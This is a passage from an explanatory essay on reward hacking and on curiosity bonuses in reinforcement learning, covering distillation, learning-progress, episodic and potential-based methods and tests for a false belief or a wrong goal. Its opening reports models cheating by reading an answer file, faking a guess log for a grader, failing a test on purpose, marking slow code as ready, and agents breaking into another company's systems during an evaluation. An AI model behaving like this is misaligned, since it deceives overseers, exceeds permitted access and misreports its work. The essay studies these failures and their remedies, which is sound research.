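OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B behaved similarly in a guessing game. It had 15 tries to find a number between 1 and 1,024 from unreliable hints, but it could also open a file containing the answer. It cheated in 41 of 98 runs. When the prompt warned that a grader would read its log of guesses, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs and faked the log in 26 of those. It cheated much less when the prompt said that a grader would review all its commands.

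Changing the description of the grader changed what these models did, so they were not just repeating a fixed habit of cheating. This does not show that they calculated which action would earn the most reward. In another task, DeepSeek v4 Pro could pass one of six tests only by deliberately giving a wrong answer. It did this more often when a single failure meant a score of zero than when an honest answer would still earn 5/6. But it did not respond to the size of the partial score, whereas an agent that maximised expected reward would have.

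Agents may also try to find out how they are scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. The independent evaluator METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

### When the theory of the reward is wrong

Several of these models acted on false or unsupported beliefs about scoring or success. In another run of the chart task, heavy load on the computer made the timings erratic. DeepSeek v4 Pro's readings ranged from 164 to 811 milliseconds, all above the limit of 150. The model then measured the main part of the program at about 129 milliseconds, guessed 20 for the rest, concluded that the total was 149, and marked the work as ready.

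The researchers repeated their earlier test here and told the model that the automatic check was on again. This time the message did not deter the model, which marked the work as ready in 55 of 57 runs with the message, compared with 73 of 96 without it. The model may have convinced itself that its program was fast enough to pass the check. But in some runs it reasoned that it could try again if the program failed, so it may not have been convinced.

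A smaller experiment gave the project with 258 errors to another coding model, Qwen-3-Coder-30B. The model started real repairs in 1 of 100 runs when told that only a complete fix would earn credit, and in 41 of 100 when promised credit for each error fixed. It received no reward in either case. The model mentioned grading in only 7 of the 100 partial-credit runs, so the promise may have worked as an encouraging cue rather than through an explicit belief about the reward.

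Together, these experiments show that an agent can act on its theory of the reward whether or not the theory is true. A language model might therefore also blow up its ship because it concludes that a flash means points, even if it understands what the self-destruct button does and has no lasting attraction to flashes. This is a false belief about the reward, not the button, and telling the model the scoring rule should correct it if the model believes what it is told. GPT-OSS-120B did not always believe its prompt. In some runs where the prompt said that a grader would review its commands, it reasoned that the rule might not be enforced and opened the file anyway.

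## What prevents or exposes these failures?

The three cases of the ship need different remedies. The table lists each remedy, what it leaves unfixed, and a test that exposes the fault.

| Fault | Test that exposes it | Remedy | What the remedy doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (case A) | Retrain the agent without the bonus | A bonus that doesn't pay for noise, or one the agent has to pay back | False beliefs, and errors in the game's own score |
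| Belief (case B) | Force or block the button at random moments | Train on those presses, or show the hidden cause | A reward that really does favour explosions |
| Goal (case C) | Make the agent choose between a flash and a cleared level | Training levels in which flashes and progress come apart | Proxies that nobody has thought of |

### A prediction task without chance

Random network distillation, the OpenAI bonus described earlier, is meant to avoid the noisy-TV problem by giving the agent's network something other than the next frame to predict. If f(x) is the output of the fixed random network, called the target network, for frame x, and f̂(x) is the second network's imitation of it, the bonus is the squared distance between them:

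r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network predicts the target network's output for a frame that has already arrived, so it doesn't have to predict future frames. Suppose the explosion turns the screen white or black at random. A network that predicts the next frame would be left with a squared error of 0.25. But the target network has one fixed output for white and another for black. The second network can learn both, so the bonus fades even though the order of the colours stays unpredictable.

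OpenAI called the method "immune to the noisy-TV problem" because the target network's output involves no chance and the second network, which has the same architecture, can reproduce it. One concern was that the second network might reproduce the target too well, so that new frames would no longer earn a bonus. Burda and colleagues tested this by training the second network mostly on images of handwritten zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. Its error on new images of that digit was high when it had trained on few examples and fell as the number increased, as a measure of novelty should.

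However, this reasoning only covers randomness in which frame comes next. If each explosion fills the screen with fresh static, the frame itself is new every time. Even 200 black-or-white pixels can form about 10⁶⁰ different pictures, so the second network will practically never receive the same one twice.

*Curiosity-Critic* tests this in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern of 200 black-or-white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent trains a world model to predict a cell's pattern from its position. The researchers measured the model's average error on the left half after 35,000 steps, in five runs per method.

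| Bonus | Final error | Share of late training spent in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Distillation, given the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

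The distillation bonus failed almost completely when its input contained the noise, but did slightly better than random moves when its input was only the agent's position. This suggests that the choice of input matters more than the choice of formula. A designer could leave the flash out of the bonus's input, or reward new map coordinates, as in the later Pokémon agent. But the designer then has to know which parts of the screen don't matter, and much of curiosity's appeal was that it worked without such knowledge.

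The researchers attribute the visit-count agent's poor result to the time it spent on noisy cells. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent spent more of its late training in the learnable half than the randomly moving agent did, yet ended with more than twice the error.

### Paying for progress

Another approach is to reward the agent for improving its predictions. If the flash is unpredictable, the agent can't get better at predicting it, so it should get no reward from it.

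The simplest version compares the error on a frame just before and just after the network trains on it. But a network can seem to improve on noise. Suppose it predicts 0.5 for the random flash, the flash is white (1), and training moves the prediction to 0.6. The squared error on that white frame falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent gets a bonus of 0.09. A black frame then pulls the prediction back down and produces another bonus, even though the network has learned nothing useful. In the grid world, agents with this bonus ended up with a worse world model than agents that moved at random.

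Curiosity-Critic adds a second network, the critic, which estimates how much error will remain once the world model has learned all it can. The bonus is the current error minus this estimate. For the random flash, the error and the estimate both settle near 0.25, so the bonus almost disappears. For a flash that always looks the same, the remaining error is zero, so the agent earns a bonus until the world model has learned it.

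The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict. Its estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 steps. It should also correct its own mistakes, since an estimate that is too low keeps the bonus high, which draws the agent back and gives the critic more examples. The researchers have so far tested the method only in this grid, and they measured the world model's accuracy rather than success at a game.

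Hou and colleagues solve the problem of false progress differently. Their second network learns how large an error the previous version of the world model would typically have made in a given situation. The agent earns

r_int = (expected logarithm of the previous error) − (logarithm of the current error)

Comparing the current error with a typical earlier error, rather than a single one, stops one lucky update from looking like progress. But because the bonus uses a logarithm, halving an error from 0.01 to 0.005 gives the same bonus as halving it from 1 to 0.5, so an ordinary, learnable flash could keep producing a bonus as long as the network improves even slightly. In a test with images of digits, the bonus reached zero after about 150 steps for both repeated and random images.

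They also tested the bonus on a simulated car in a valley, where they divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. The noisy version added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Bonus | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
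| Disagreement among several networks | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Episodic memory | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least to noise, but without noise it explored less than three of the other methods shown here, so a designer might reasonably prefer one of those for a game with little randomness. Its lead in the noisy version is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results varied widely between them.

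A related idea is to reward the agent when an observation changes its beliefs about the hidden state of the game. In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) gave agents this reward in small mazes. These agents were less distracted by random observations than agents rewarded for prediction errors.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It compares two ways of playing by whether a record of one could be turned into a convincing record of the other using random numbers. If the rule behind some static is already known, a record of that static adds nothing, because anyone could produce one by flipping coins. If the first record can be turned into the second but not the reverse, the first way of playing explores strictly more. The paper proves that some bonuses based on beliefs,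 including one for the total information gained, always favour the better explorer. The proof covers a finite set of possible worlds, each of which the agent considers possible at the start. The paper also shows that such bonuses can be hard or impossible to compute.

### Remembering what has already appeared

An agent can also compare each observation with a memory of earlier ones. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes this method, called episodic curiosity. A network is trained to predict whether two observations occurred close together in time or far apart, and the agent earns a bonus only for an observation that the network predicts is far from everything in memory. A television that switches randomly between a few channels soon stops producing a bonus, because all the programmes are in memory even though their order is still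 unpredictable.

The method also helped when the distraction was predictable in principle. In one set of 3D mazes, agents carry a laser-like gadget that marks walls. An agent given a bonus for surprise kept marking walls instead of looking for the item it was supposed to find, apparently because its network couldn't learn what the marks would look like. The agent with a memory explored the maze.

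In the ship example, the incentive to die depends largely on when the memory is cleared. Hou and colleagues describe episodic bonuses as rewards for situations that are new within the current game. If the memory starts empty in each game, the flash is new again after every restart, and so is everything near the start. An agent that also counts bonuses from later games could then gain by dying, and this incentive would never fade. The designer could keep the memory across games or stop counting bonuses at death, but the second choice would bring back the excessive caution that Burda and colleagues wanted to avoid.

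A memory also offers little protection against noise that takes many forms. In the test with digits, one starting image led to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. The episodic method Hou and colleagues tried kept favouring that starting image over one that simply repeated.

### A bonus that cancels out

Each of these methods tries to make the bonus track something worth learning. A designer can instead make the agent pay the bonus back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives

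F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping.

Suppose the flash has a potential of 5, every other situation has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. Entering the flash gives a reward of 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95, and leaving it gives 0.99 × 0 − 5 = −5. The second reward comes one step later, so its value at the moment of entering is 0.99 × −5 = −4.95. The two rewards therefore add up to zero, as would the rewards for a hundred flashes.

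The same cancellation happens along any path. Written out from the first situation s₀, the discounted payments are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once. If play goes on indefinitely, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change that because it is already in s₀. Suppose flying on is worth 0.3 and exploding is worth 0 in a state with potential 2. With shaping, the values become −1.7 and −2, so flying on is still better by 0.3.

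When a game can end, the discounted potential of the final situation also remains. This matters for a ship that can destroy itself. If the game ends on the flash, the agent collects 4.95 and never takes the step that would subtract 5, so shaping would give it a reason to explode. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier solution that sets the potential to zero whenever the game ends, so an explosion that ends the game earns no extra reward.

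Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial value estimates have the potential added to them. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about the value of each state. A bad guess slows learning, but experience can correct it.

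### Making curiosity repay its bonuses

An ordinary curiosity bonus rewards the agent for seeing the flash and never subtracts that reward later. The bonus also changes as the agent learns, whereas the original potential depends only on the situation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore lists visit counts, prediction error and distillation among the bonuses that are not potential-based and can change which policy is best.

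In 2024, Forbes and colleagues introduced a method that makes such a bonus cancel out by the end of the game. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step, when the method subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a bonus of 1 earned 100 steps before the end becomes a deduction of about 2.7. Forbes and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged as long as a bonus never depends on the agent's later actions, which is true of most curiosity bonuses.

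Deducting the bonuses can itself teach the agent something false. Bonuses arrive throughout the game and the whole deduction comes at the end, so the agent may learn that places near the end are bad and places near the start are good. This is backwards in a game where the goal is at the end. Forbes and colleagues say these associations can slow training, though the agent will eventually unlearn them. To reduce the problem, they subtract the average bonus from each bonus. They also developed a more general method that can deduct each bonus a fixed number of steps after the agent receives it.

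They tested these versions on a small map where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. With the largest bonus they tried and a γ of 0.995, the results were as follows:

| Bonus | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average length of a game afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | – |
| Ordinary count bonus | 6.07 million | 62 steps |
| Repaid at the end | Never | – |
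| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51 steps |
| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38 steps |

Agents trained with the ordinary bonus played slowly, probably because they could collect more of it by taking longer to reach the goal. Repaying the bonus after 10 steps removed most of this delay. The agent in the third row had the same guarantee as the last two but learned nothing, which shows that a guarantee about the best policy doesn't ensure that an agent will find it.

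The problem was worse in Montezuma's Revenge, where Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that none of the earlier methods with such a guarantee, including their own, did better than the plain distillation bonus. One of those methods shrinks the bonus to zero before training ends. Their new method changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which action looks best. If flying on is worth 0.3 points, exploding is worth 0, and the flash would add a bonus of 1, the method cuts that bonus to just under 0.3. The agent can still receive bonuses for as long as it trains, and it did better than with distillation alone.

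The guarantee assumes that the agent knows the true value of each action, but in practice the method must use the agent's estimates. If the agent falsely believes that exploding scores 0.5 points, the method will treat exploding as the best action and leave the bonus for exploding unchanged. It can therefore fix case A without fixing case B.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues examined how much repayment changes actual play in their grid-world games. They trained agents with and without repayment, using three bonuses that rewarded rarely visited situations, surprise and unpredictable actions. They compared where each agent spent its time with where an agent without a bonus did. Their measure runs from 0, when the two agents divide their time identically, to 2, when they never visit the same position.

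If repayment removed the influence of the bonus, this number should have fallen, but it fell in only 5 of 12 combinations of bonus and map. With the bonus for unpredictable actions, it dropped from 0.99 to 0.55 on a map with two doors, but with the count bonus it rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on an empty map. A higher number isn't always bad, because the agents without a bonus didn't play perfectly either. Still, agents with a proven guarantee often played quite differently from agents without a bonus, presumably because training stopped before any of them reached the best policy.

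Repayment also had a mixed effect on learning. Agents with the count bonus learned the largest key-and-door map in 6 of 10 runs with repayment, up from 4 without it, but they learned the two-door map in 7 of 10 runs, down from all 10.

Potential-based shaping also preserves any flaws in the original reward. In NetHack, it would have left the reward of 50 for a hallucinated Oracle as attractive as before. A better check for success fixed that task.

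### Experiments on a belief

Forcing the agent to press the self-destruct button at random moments can expose a false belief about the button. Blocking the button when the agent tries to press it can be just as informative.

In the example with hidden energy levels, 92 of 140 explosions were followed by a flash. Suppose the experimenter replaces a randomly chosen half of the presses that caused these explosions with presses of a harmless button. About 46 flashes will follow the 70 remaining explosions, and about 46 will follow the 70 harmless presses. The explosions therefore have no effect on the flashes, even though about two thirds of them seemed to work.

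Each test covers moments that the other may miss. Blocking concentrates on situations where the agent does blow itself up, and it saves ships. Forcing also covers situations where the agent never presses the button and a false belief could otherwise last indefinitely.

The number of trials needed depends on the size of the effect. An agent that learned from the recordings expects a flash after 66% of explosions and 15% of other moments. Twenty forced presses of each button would normally be enough to refute a gap that large. To rule out a gap of 5 percentage points, the experimenter would need more than 500 presses of each. That many are easy to collect in an emulator, but not in an online game with other players.

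The test only exposes the error. To correct it, the designer has to let the agent learn from the forced presses, and those presses have to make up enough of the data to outweigh the misleading experience. A few random presses mixed into ordinary play hardly changed the estimates of the agent in the sluggish ship.

Another remedy is to reveal the hidden cause. If the screen showed the energy level on a gauge, the agent could learn that flashes are common at low energy and rare otherwise, with or without an explosion. But the designer has to suspect the right cause, and the network might still not use the gauge. The agent may also learn to depend on the gauge and play badly in a version of the game without it. A gauge wouldn't help with a belief that arose from a few coincidences.

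A designer can also mask the flash by replacing it with an ordinary frame. When to do this depends on whether the agent sees the cue before or after it acts. The Pong agents used the opponent's paddle to decide where to move, so hiding it changed their play at once. The ship's flash comes after the button press, so masking it will not change a trained agent's first press.

The designer therefore has to retrain the agent with the mask in place. If the retrained agent doesn't explode, the flash was probably the attraction. This doesn't show whether the old agent was right about what caused the flash, so the designer still needs to force or block the button to test that. Masking also hurts learning when the flash is useful, as it may have been for the agent that learned to bowl strikes.

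These experiments need little more than control over the game, yet nobody has reported running them on the investing agent or the skating agents.

### Separating the goal from the proxy

An agent that has learned the wrong goal may still answer every question about the game's controls correctly. To expose the goal, the designer has to build a situation in which the agent can't achieve both the proxy and the intended goal.

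Suppose the ship comes to two gates. One clears the level without a flash, and the other produces a flash without clearing the level. If the agent picks the flash in 90 of 100 trials, it clearly prefers the flash. If it does so in 55, the result could easily be chance. The designer should swap the gates at random, because otherwise an agent that always flies to the right could look like one that seeks flashes. It also helps to run some trials with only one gate. If the agent can't get through the gate that clears the level even when it is the only one, it may be choosing the flash because it lacks the skill to clear the level.

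The agent should also have a chance to learn what each gate does before the trials. Otherwise, it might pick the flash because it falsely believes the flash clears the level.

This test identifies the proxy, which a drop in total score in an altered Atari game does not do, but it can detect only proxies the designer already suspects.

The remedy is to train agents on situations where the proxy and the intended goal conflict, often enough that following the proxy lowers their reward. In CoinRun, including such situations in 2% of levels made the error much rarer, but there is no rule for what share a new game will need. Each added level also takes time to design and leaves less training for ordinary play.

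The designer should reserve some kinds of separation between a proxy and what it stands for, using them only for testing. If every misleading flash in training comes from a timer, the agent may learn to ignore flashes when a timer is visible and still chase all the others. A test in which an enemy causes the flash would reveal this, but more levels with timers would not.

Levels with a timer can correct a false belief as well as a wrong goal, since they contain flashes without explosions and flashes without progress. If a designer adds these levels and changes the bonus at the same time, the ship may stop destroying itself. That may be enough for one game, but the designer won't know which change worked, and so won't know which fault to look for when the next agent does something strange.
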